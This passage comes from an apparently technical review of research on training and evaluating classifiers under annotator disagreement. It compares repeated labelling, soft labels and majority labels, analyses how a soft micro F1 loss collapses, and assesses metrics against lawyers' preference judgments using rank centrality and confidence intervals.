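Repeated labelling or soft labels were among the best methods in 70 of the 78 settings (89.7 per cent). Seven of the eight exceptions are on MFRC, which has only 12 settings. Both methods beat majority labels in all 12, but other methods did better in those seven. The reason isn't obvious, since TAG, like MFRC, allows several classes per item and has no exceptions.

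In 26 settings, one of the other methods was trained directly on the evaluation metric, which was either the Jensen-Shannon score or soft accuracy (soft micro F1 on MFRC and TAG). Even then, the two simple methods matched or beat that method in 23 settings. The three exceptions are again on MFRC.

Repeated labelling and soft labels were about equally good overall. Soft labels did better on ArMIS, and repeated labelling did better with LLaMA on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI, which led to the hypothesis that large models benefit more from separate labels. The extra updates from repeated labelling don't seem to explain its advantage, because Kurniawan and colleagues found that training on soft labels for as many iterations didn't improve the results. The noisier updates of repeated labelling are therefore a more likely cause. However, the researchers give no figures for this check, and they didn't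 tune LLaMA's learning rate, which may have suited one method better than the other.

### Why training on soft micro F1 can collapse

On HS-Brexit, TwHIN-BERT trained on soft accuracy (which equals soft micro F1 when each item has one class) gave hate speech a probability of zero for every test tweet, so its entropy correlation was undefined. On TAG, RoBERTa trained on soft micro F1 scored much lower on that metric than RoBERTa trained with repeated labelling.

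Kurniawan and colleagues blame class imbalance, without going into the mechanism, but the formulas suggest one. Suppose that 10 of 100 tweets are hate speech, that annotators are unanimous on all of them, and that the model can't yet tell the tweets apart. It has to give them all the same probability q of being hate speech. Its soft accuracy is then

0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

which is highest at q = 0. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.1, the true share. Soft accuracy thus rewards the model for ignoring the rare class before it has learned to recognize it.

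A predicted probability near zero is then difficult to raise. For a tweet that everyone considers hate speech, the gradient on the "hate" logit has size 1 − q under cross-entropy and q(1 − q) under the soft accuracy loss, where q is the model's probability for "hate". If q is 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the soft accuracy loss gives the model only a hundredth of the correction on the tweets it has most wrong.

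Soft macro F1 doesn't have the first problem because it gives both classes equal weight. In the same example, a prediction of zero has a soft F1 of 0 for hate speech and 0.95 for the other class, an average of 0.47. The average is highest, at 0.50, when q is 0.1. This fits the researchers' observation that the collapse disappeared when they trained on soft macro F1.

The calculation is slightly different for TAG. When the model raises its probability for an area of law on a group of texts it can't tell apart, soft micro F1 improves only if the share of lawyers who chose that area is still above the prediction on more than F/2 of those texts, where F is the current score. With a score of 0.64, that means 32 per cent of them. An average text in the lawyers' corpus has about three of the 32 areas, so an average area applies to only about 9 per cent of texts. Until the model has learned to recognize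 an area, it therefore usually scores best by predicting zero for it.

The vote-counting ensemble also predicted zero for several areas on TAG, perhaps because an annotator's predicted probability for a rare area may never exceed 50 per cent.

### The comparison by Uma and colleagues

Kurniawan and colleagues contrast the success of repeated labelling with earlier work, including the survey by Uma and colleagues. The survey compared 16 training methods with training on gold labels. Its statistics are stronger because it repeated each training 10 or 30 times and tested the differences for significance. Its tasks are also more objective and include tagging words in tweets, deciding whether a phrase refers to something the text has already mentioned, recognizing relations in medical sentences, and judging textual entailment, an early form of language inference.

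The table shows accuracy against gold labels. "Plain soft labels" are the vote shares without any transformation.

| Dataset | Majority labels | Repeated labelling | Plain soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word tags | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| Earlier mentions | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Medical relations | 75.2 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Entailment | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| LabelMe | 80.2 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10H | 65.3 | 68.5 | 66.5 |

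On four of the six datasets, repeated labelling and plain soft labels scored within 0.3 points of each other, as expected, since their losses have the same minimum. The exceptions are the earlier-mentions dataset and CIFAR-10H. These had too many annotations for full repeated labelling, so Uma and colleagues entered each distinct label once and multiplied its loss by its number of votes. On CIFAR-10H, this made the total loss for an image about 51 times as large as the soft-label loss without changing the minimum. The extra two points therefore probably come from the size or noise of the training steps.

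The survey's comparison nevertheless seems to favour soft labels, because it reports the best of several kinds for each dataset, such as softmax labels on LabelMe. Uma and colleagues also used the same transformed labels for testing, so the choice affected the soft metrics. On LabelMe, cross-entropy was 1.64 with soft labels and 2.57 with repeated labelling, but the test labels were softmax labels, and only the soft-label model had trained on those. On the two datasets where the test labels were plain vote shares, the methods tied on medical relations (0.31 each) and repeated labelling did slightly better on CIFAR-10H (1.06 against 1.11).

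The two studies therefore agree more than Kurniawan and colleagues suggest. In the survey, both methods also had lower cross-entropy than majority labels on all six datasets.

The survey also helps explain why annotator ranking did little for majority labels. Uma and colleagues tested a similar method, weighting each item by how much its annotators agreed. The weighting changed accuracy by less than one point on every dataset except LabelMe, where it added five. Removing the items with below-average agreement lowered accuracy from 78.1 to 72.2 per cent on the word-tag task and from 90.7 to 68.5 on the earlier-mention task, though it raised accuracy to 86.1 on LabelMe.

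### Marking passages in legal texts

The other apparent conflict is with the 2024 study of the lawyers' corpus, in which separate labels did worse than majority labels. Each lawyer had chosen an area of law and then highlighted the passages that supported the choice. The researchers trained a model to find these passages, given the text and the area.

The majority version contained only words that more than half of the lawyers had highlighted. If one lawyer marked "I was fired from work" and another marked "fired from work", the majority passage was "fired from work". With repeated labelling, the model trained on both lawyers' passages.

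The table shows F1 scores in per cent, with majority labels first and repeated labelling second. A passage counts as correct only if it starts and ends in exactly the right place. The word score gives credit for partial overlap.

| Model and test labels | Exact passages | Words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, majority passages | 18.2 / 11.8 | 53.0 / 52.8 |
| BERT, the best-matching lawyer's passages | 23.3 / 19.9 | 57.1 / 57.3 |
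| DeBERTaV3, majority passages | 19.0 / 18.2 | 55.2 / 55.7 |

With BERT, training on majority labels was clearly better than training on separate labels at identifying exact passages, but no better at identifying individual words. Both models had evidently learned which words mattered, but the one trained on separate labels was worse at finding passage boundaries, where lawyers often differ. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because the majority-trained model learns the same rule that produced the majority test passages. The gap shrinks from 6.4 to 3.4 points when the test passages come from a single lawyer.

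Kurniawan and colleagues suggest in the later study that repeated labelling may struggle with tasks like this because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the length of the text. With five possible tags per word, a 20-word text has up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, tag sequences, and five lawyers will rarely choose the same one. But with DeBERTaV3, an improved version of BERT, the gap was only 0.8 points, about the same as the variation between runs, even though the number of possible sequences was the same. That number therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the result is only weak evidence against separate labels in general.

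### Limits of the comparison

The 68 wins out of 78 are much weaker evidence than 68 wins in 78 independent experiments would be, because they come from only 13 pairs of model and dataset, each scored on six metrics. Four of the metrics are soft, and majority labels are at a disadvantage on most of those four because they train a model to be overconfident. On the hard metrics alone, repeated labelling won in 19 of 26 settings and soft labels in 18.

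Soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score also measure nearly the same thing, so a method that does well on one is rewarded twice. Cross-entropy does not always agree with the Jensen-Shannon score, although Kurniawan and colleagues left it out because they expected the two to agree closely. On CIFAR-10H, Uma and colleagues found a much better cross-entropy with soft labels than with majority labels (1.11 against 2.63) but a slightly worse Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.427 against 0.399). The choice of metrics can therefore determine which method ranks first, and the lawyers who later compared predictions on TAG ranked the methods differently again.

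The counts also don't show how large the wins were. On TAG, majority labels already had a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.985 with RoBERTa, so no method could have gained more than 0.015. The researchers don't define what counts as a clear win or as being among the best, and they report no significance tests for the comparison. Three runs are few for the smaller datasets. On HS-Brexit, the majority-label models' macro F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs.

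The LLaMA results are the least reliable. When trained on majority labels, LLaMA scored lower than the other models on soft accuracy or soft micro F1 on four of the six English datasets, despite being about 80 times as large. The default settings may explain this, in which case proper tuning could remove the advantage of repeated labelling with LLaMA. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and LLaMA 3 from 2024, so even results from well-tuned versions might not hold for the much stronger models available in late 2026.

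Other researchers can repeat most of the comparison because the code and five of the datasets are public. TAG must stay private because its texts are confidential requests for help, and some cases are so unusual that they would identify the person even without a name. *Same Target, Different Basins* gives the main result some independent support from images. In its CIFAR-10H experiments, soft labels and labels drawn one at a time were practically tied, and both had a much better cross-entropy than majority labels.

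## Testing the metrics against human preference

The ranking of the 14 training methods depends partly on the metric, so researchers also need a way to decide which metrics to trust. They call this meta-evaluation, and it usually means checking whether a metric ranks systems in the same order as people do.

### The model from machine translation

Machine translation has an established procedure for this. An annual competition, the WMT metrics task, tests metrics that score translations automatically:

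1. Experts mark the errors in each translation system's output, which gives every system a human score.
2. Each metric scores the same output.
3. The organisers measure how well the metric's scores agree with the human ones.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) analyses data from 2023 and 2024, with 12 to 26 systems and 557 to 1,976 pieces of text per language pair.

Step 3 needs its own measure, and researchers traditionally used the Pearson correlation, which is high when the points on a plot lie close to a straight line. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that many have moved away from it because a single system that is far worse than the others can produce a high correlation, even if the metric doesn't distinguish between the others. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it is the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as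 people do.

The 2024 competition used a refinement called soft pairwise accuracy, which compares degrees of confidence. Suppose the human scores put one system ahead of another with 95 per cent confidence, and the metric does so with 60 per cent. Pairwise accuracy counts this as full agreement, while the soft version deducts 0.35 for the pair.

The outcome also depends on which systems are tested. Translations can fail in adequacy, by getting the meaning wrong, or in fluency, by sounding unnatural. If the systems differ mostly in adequacy, their human scores will too, and metrics that are sensitive to adequacy will match those scores better. Shayegh and Kazemi found that the balance between adequacy and fluency differs a lot between years and language pairs. The same could happen with human label variation. If the training methods in a test differ mainly in how overconfident they make a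 model, the test will favour metrics that penalize overconfidence.

A metric that ranks whole systems well may still be unreliable for single outputs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a benchmark's scores with experts' preferences between long answers to research questions. The overall score matched the experts' preferences nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, but the recall and citation scores matched them in only 42 to 47 per cent of cases.

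### Predicted against actual distributions

Kurniawan and colleagues ran two preference studies, both on TAG, the private dataset of requests for legal help. They reported one in a February 2025 preprint and the other in the 2026 article.

For the preprint, Kurniawan and colleagues tested RoBERTa and LLaMA with 13 training methods each, leaving out ambiguous labelling. They sampled about 28 texts for each combination. A lawyer first read the text alone and marked the areas of law that applied. The lawyer then saw two distributions over those areas, the model's prediction and the annotators' actual one, and chose the more accurate, or answered "both" or "neither". A combination's human score was the share of times lawyers selected its prediction.

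The table shows how each metric correlated with these human scores. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, so extreme values can't dominate it.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.442 | 0.335 |
| Macro F1 | 0.318 | 0.271 |
| Entropy correlation | −0.196 | −0.338 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.692 | 0.272 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.611 | 0.379 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.291 | 0.164 |

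Only the Pearson correlations of the Jensen-Shannon score and soft micro F1 were significant, and none of the rank correlations were. The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that the proposed soft metric correlates best with human preference. This claim rests on the Spearman correlations, which were 0.379 for soft micro F1 (p = 0.06) and 0.272 for the Jensen-Shannon score (p = 0.19). With 25 combinations (the researchers excluded one), a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so this difference is very weak evidence that soft micro F1 is the better metric.

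The Jensen-Shannon score's drop from 0.692 to 0.272 is more informative, because it suggests that a few combinations with very low scores produced most of the Pearson correlation. Translation researchers had already encountered this problem.

The lawyers also agreed little with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.167. Kurniawan and colleagues expected this because the task is subjective and the lawyers drew on their own experience. That may be the cause, but with agreement this low, another group of lawyers might have ranked the methods differently.

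The lawyers' task also didn't match what the metrics measure. Every metric in the table except entropy correlation can only go down when a perfect prediction moves away from the annotators' distribution. But a lawyer has no reason to prefer either of two identical distributions, and one who thinks the annotators overlooked an area of law may prefer a prediction because it differs from theirs.

### Choosing between two methods

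In the 2026 article, Kurniawan and colleagues showed lawyers a text with the predictions of two training methods and had them choose one, both or neither. The lawyers no longer saw the actual distribution. Eighteen lawyers made about 1,200 judgments on 445 texts. Each pair of methods received about eight judgments with each model, made by four or five lawyers on three or four texts.

The researchers turned the judgments into a ranking with rank centrality, an algorithm that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) developed in *Rank Centrality* for data such as sports results. For example, if there are three methods, A, B and C, with eight judgments per pair, A and B might tie four to four, A might beat C six to two, and C might beat B five to three. A would then have ten wins in total, and B and C would have seven each.

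Now imagine a walker who moves between the methods. At each step the walker picks one of the other two at random, and moves there with a probability equal to the share of judgments that it won against the current method. From A, the walker picks B half the time and then moves with probability 4/8, so the chance of going from A to B is 0.25. These are all the chances:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
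|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 (stays) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.438 (stays) | 0.313 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.438 (stays) |

In the long run the walker spends 45 per cent of the time at A, 29 per cent at B and 26 per cent at C. These shares are the methods' scores. At these values, the probability arriving at A in each step (0.288 × 0.25 + 0.260 × 0.375 = 0.17) equals the probability leaving it (0.452 × 0.375 = 0.17), and the same holds for B and C. B scores higher than C, despite having the same number of wins and losing to C directly, because it did better against A, the strongest method.

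The algorithm has a justification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each competitor i a strength w_i and assumes that

P(j beats i) = w_j / (w_i + w_j)

If the judgments follow this model, the scores converge to the strengths as judgments accumulate. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments per pair, so halving the error takes four times as many judgments. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues, rank centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the model. But the model gives each method only one strength, so it can't represent a method that does better on housing disputes and worse on employment cases.

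With RoBERTa, the method trained on soft macro F1 scored 0.126 and majority labels scored 0.076, so the model implies that lawyers would prefer the former 62 per cent of the time. Detecting a preference of that size reliably from direct comparisons would take about 125 judgments, but each pair had only eight. Rank centrality is more precise than direct comparison because it also uses each method's results against the other eleven. Even so, if all judgments were independent and none were ties, an average score of 0.077 would have a standard error of about 0.015. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found the same problem in large collections of human preferences, where most margins were so small that detecting them would take far more judgments than researchers usually collect.

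### How stable the lawyers' rankings were

The two studies asked lawyers about the same training methods on the same dataset, so their rankings can be compared:

| Method | RoBERTa, 2025 | RoBERTa, 2026 | LLaMA, 2025 | LLaMA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft macro F1 loss | 9 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Jensen-Shannon loss | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Annotator ranking, by agreement with the majority | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
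| Two outputs | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Repeated labelling | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Smallest loss | 2 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Majority label | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Soft micro F1 loss | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Largest loss | 12 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Annotator ranking, by size of majority | 5 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Annotator ensemble, averaging probabilities | 11 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Annotator ensemble, counting votes | 13 | 13 | 11 | 12 |

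The rank correlation between the studies is 0.40 for RoBERTa and 0.16 for LLaMA, and with 13 methods, neither differs significantly from zero. The change of question may partly explain the low correlations, but a metric can hardly be expected to match a human ranking that human judges don't reproduce.

The rankings also differ between the models. In the 2026 study, the correlation between the RoBERTa and LLaMA columns is −0.07, and the method trained on soft macro F1 came first with one model and last with the other. The lawyers only partly favoured the methods that had scored best on the metrics. Repeated labelling came sixth and eighth, and with LLaMA it ranked below plain majority labels. Soft labels did better, coming fifth and first.

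### The final correlations

The next table gives the Pearson correlations between each metric and the lawyers' scores in the 2026 study, with rough 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Metric | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.787 (0.42 to 0.93) | 0.002 (−0.55 to 0.55) |
| Macro F1 | 0.774 (0.39 to 0.93) | 0.087 (−0.49 to 0.61) |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 (−0.29 to 0.76) | 0.125 (−0.46 to 0.63) |
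| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.674 (0.20 to 0.89) | 0.539 (−0.02 to 0.84) |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.804 (0.45 to 0.94) | 0.343 (−0.26 to 0.75) |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.753 (0.35 to 0.92) | 0.213 (−0.38 to 0.68) |

The article reports p-values but no intervals. These come from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For 13 methods that is 0.32. A correlation of 0.804 becomes z = 1.11, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.73, and converting back gives 0.45 to 0.94. (Entropy correlation with RoBERTa has only 12 methods because it was undefined for one of the ensembles.)

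Every metric except entropy correlation was significant with RoBERTa, but none was with LLaMA. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the Jensen-Shannon score and soft micro F1 are among the best metrics for human label variation. They recommend reporting both, and choosing soft micro F1 when a team can use only one or has to explain the result to non-specialists.

The RoBERTa results don't favour soft metrics over hard ones. Ordinary micro F1, which ignores how the votes were split, had a correlation of 0.787, just behind soft micro F1 and ahead of the Jensen-Shannon score. Soft and hard micro F1 were computed on the same 13 methods, and errors in the lawyers' scores affect both correlations, so overlapping intervals alone can't show whether the correlations differ. Williams's test accounts for this dependence. Even if the two metrics correlated with each other at 0.99, which would make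 the comparison very precise, the test statistic would be only about 0.6, and significance requires 2.2.

The case for soft metrics therefore depends on LLaMA, where they had higher correlations than the hard metrics, though chance could explain each of the soft metrics' correlations. Micro F1's correlation fell from 0.787 with RoBERTa to 0.002 with LLaMA, a larger drop than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02, treating the two correlations as independent). Soft micro F1's correlation fell from 0.804 to 0.343, which could more easily be chance (p is about 0.09). Hard metrics may be less dependable across models, but two models are too few to establish that.

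LLaMA's lower correlations may also have a statistical cause. In the article's plots, its soft micro F1 scores cover a narrower range than RoBERTa's, and the same amount of noise weakens a correlation more when the methods' scores are close together. The lack of significance therefore doesn't prove that the metrics fail on large models.

With RoBERTa, outliers could instead have raised the correlations. The lawyers gave its two annotator ensembles scores of 0.024 and 0.027, while every other method had at least 0.048. Suppose a metric and the lawyers' scores were unrelated across eleven methods, and the other two methods were three standard deviations below the mean of the rest on both. The correlation across all 13 would be 0.58, high enough to be significant. A rank correlation or pairwise accuracy would show whether something like this happened, but the article gives only Pearson correlations.

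### What the lawyers were judging

The lawyers saw only areas of law with a predicted probability above 0.1, because a list of all 33 would have been hard to read. The researchers chose this threshold because it left a similar number of areas visible for every method. But the metrics counted the hidden areas too. Suppose that 80 per cent of lawyers assign a problem to housing and 50 per cent to neighbourhood disputes, and that two models predict exactly these shares. The first model gives zero to every other area, while the second gives 9 per cent to ten of them and zero to the rest. The lawyers would see identical predictions. Soft micro F1 would be 1 for the first model and 0.74 for the second, while the Jensen-Shannon score would fall only from 1 to 0.986.

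It is also unclear whether the lawyers judged how well a prediction matched the profession's views or their own. They were asked which result was more accurate just after marking the areas they considered relevant. If 60 per cent of lawyers would assign a problem to housing, a prediction of 60 per cent is correct. But those lawyers may well prefer a model that predicts 90 per cent, because that is closer to their own view. The overconfident model would then win 60 per cent of the comparisons.

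If lawyers usually preferred the prediction closer to their own choice of areas, the study was biased towards metrics that reward matching the majority, and the preferences are a poor test of soft metrics. This bias would help explain ordinary micro F1's good result with RoBERTa. Kurniawan and colleagues could check whether lawyers did this, because they recorded each lawyer's own choice before the comparison. A future study could avoid the problem by asking lawyers how ten colleagues' choices would be split and which prediction is closer to that split.

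The researchers caution that the results come from one multilabel dataset and may not hold for tasks with one label per item. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about soft accuracy, the version of the metric that most work on hate speech or language inference would use. Other teams could use its design on a public dataset such as ChaosNLI, where ordinary readers are qualified to judge.

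### When several answers are reasonable

Developers face a similar problem when they use a language model to judge other models' outputs. They usually validate the judge by checking how often it agrees with human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater thinks more than one rating is reasonable but has to choose one.

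Suppose 40 per cent of raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 30 per cent consider it clearly not toxic, and 30 per cent think either answer is reasonable. If the undecided raters all choose "not toxic", the soft label is 40 per cent toxic. If they all choose "toxic", it is 70 per cent. In both cases 70 per cent of raters accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer, but the soft label doesn't show this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which answers raters accept unless raters have instructions for what to do when several seem right, for example to choose a defined "maybe" option.

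The study compared eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with forced human choices. Mistral Small, which the usual procedure had ranked seventh of eight, was best when the standard was the full set of answers that raters would accept. By that standard, Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30 per cent less consistent with people's.

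These rankings depend on simulated data. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. They varied the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, selecting judges by KL divergence from the human soft label worked nearly as well as using the researchers' preferred measure, the squared error between the shares of people and of model answers that accept each label. At higher probabilities, the gap widened. Collecting both forced choices and all acceptable answers for 100 items was enough to correct most of the error.

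The lawyers' studies largely avoided this problem. Annotators could assign a text to several areas of law, and lawyers comparing predictions could choose both or neither. But rank centrality used only the judgments that favored one prediction, so a method's ranking did not reflect how often lawyers found it as good as its rival.

### Other standards for a metric

Human judgment is the best available standard in machine translation because there is no other way to find out how good a translation is. A team can check a predicted label distribution, however, by collecting more labels. Asking more lawyers would show whether 60 or 90 per cent of them would assign a problem to housing. If a metric is meant to measure closeness to the population's distribution, a large panel is a better test of it than human preferences. A team could rank models with each metric using five votes per item, then see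 which ranking best matches the models' squared error against a hundred votes.

Human preferences can show which errors people mind most. For instance, they could show whether lawyers are more bothered by a missing area of law or by an irrelevant one. We can't learn this from the formal requirements that Rizzi and colleagues proposed, because they include the assumption that a smaller absolute error is always better. We can't learn it from propriety either, because propriety doesn't determine how to rank two wrong predictions.

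Metrics can also be judged by the decisions they lead to. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, object that soft metrics measure whether a model's distribution matches the human one, and not whether the model makes good decisions. A moderation system eventually has to keep or delete a comment, and in their view deleting a clearly harmless comment is a worse mistake than deleting a borderline one. They therefore give each item a cost based on its votes:

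Δ_i = ln((n_yes + 1) / (n_no + 1))

The sign of Δ_i gives the majority label, and its size is the cost of getting that label wrong. Their metric, normalized excess cost, is the total cost of a classifier's mistakes divided by the total cost of all items. A comment with a three-to-two vote has a cost of ln(4/3) = 0.29, and one with a five-to-zero vote has a cost of ln 6 = 1.79. If a classifier gets one of these two comments wrong, its error rate is 50 per cent, but its normalized excess cost is 14 per cent if it mislabels the contested comment and 86 per cent if it mislabels the unanimous one.

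On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3 per cent and an excess cost of only 1.8 per cent, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided annotators. For photographs of turkeys with possible injuries, the figures were 6.7 and 4.2 per cent. However, excess cost ranked classifiers almost exactly as the error rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.98. Its correlation was about 0.90 with squared error and 0.85 to 0.89 with cross-entropy. Using excess cost therefore changes how serious a model's errors look far more than it changes which model is best. Training on the costs brought no consistent benefit on real data.

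Excess cost also depends on the assumption that items matter less when annotators disagree about them. The immigration and Brexit tweets are a clear counterexample. Where the Muslim immigrants and the other annotators split three to three, Δ is ln(4/4) = 0, so a classifier can get every such tweet wrong and still have an excess cost of zero on them. To score well on soft accuracy, a model would at least have to predict an even split. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that developers could use low costs to excuse poor performance on examples that affect marginalized groups. They recommend using a diverse pool of annotators and checking whether low agreement is concentrated in items about particular groups.
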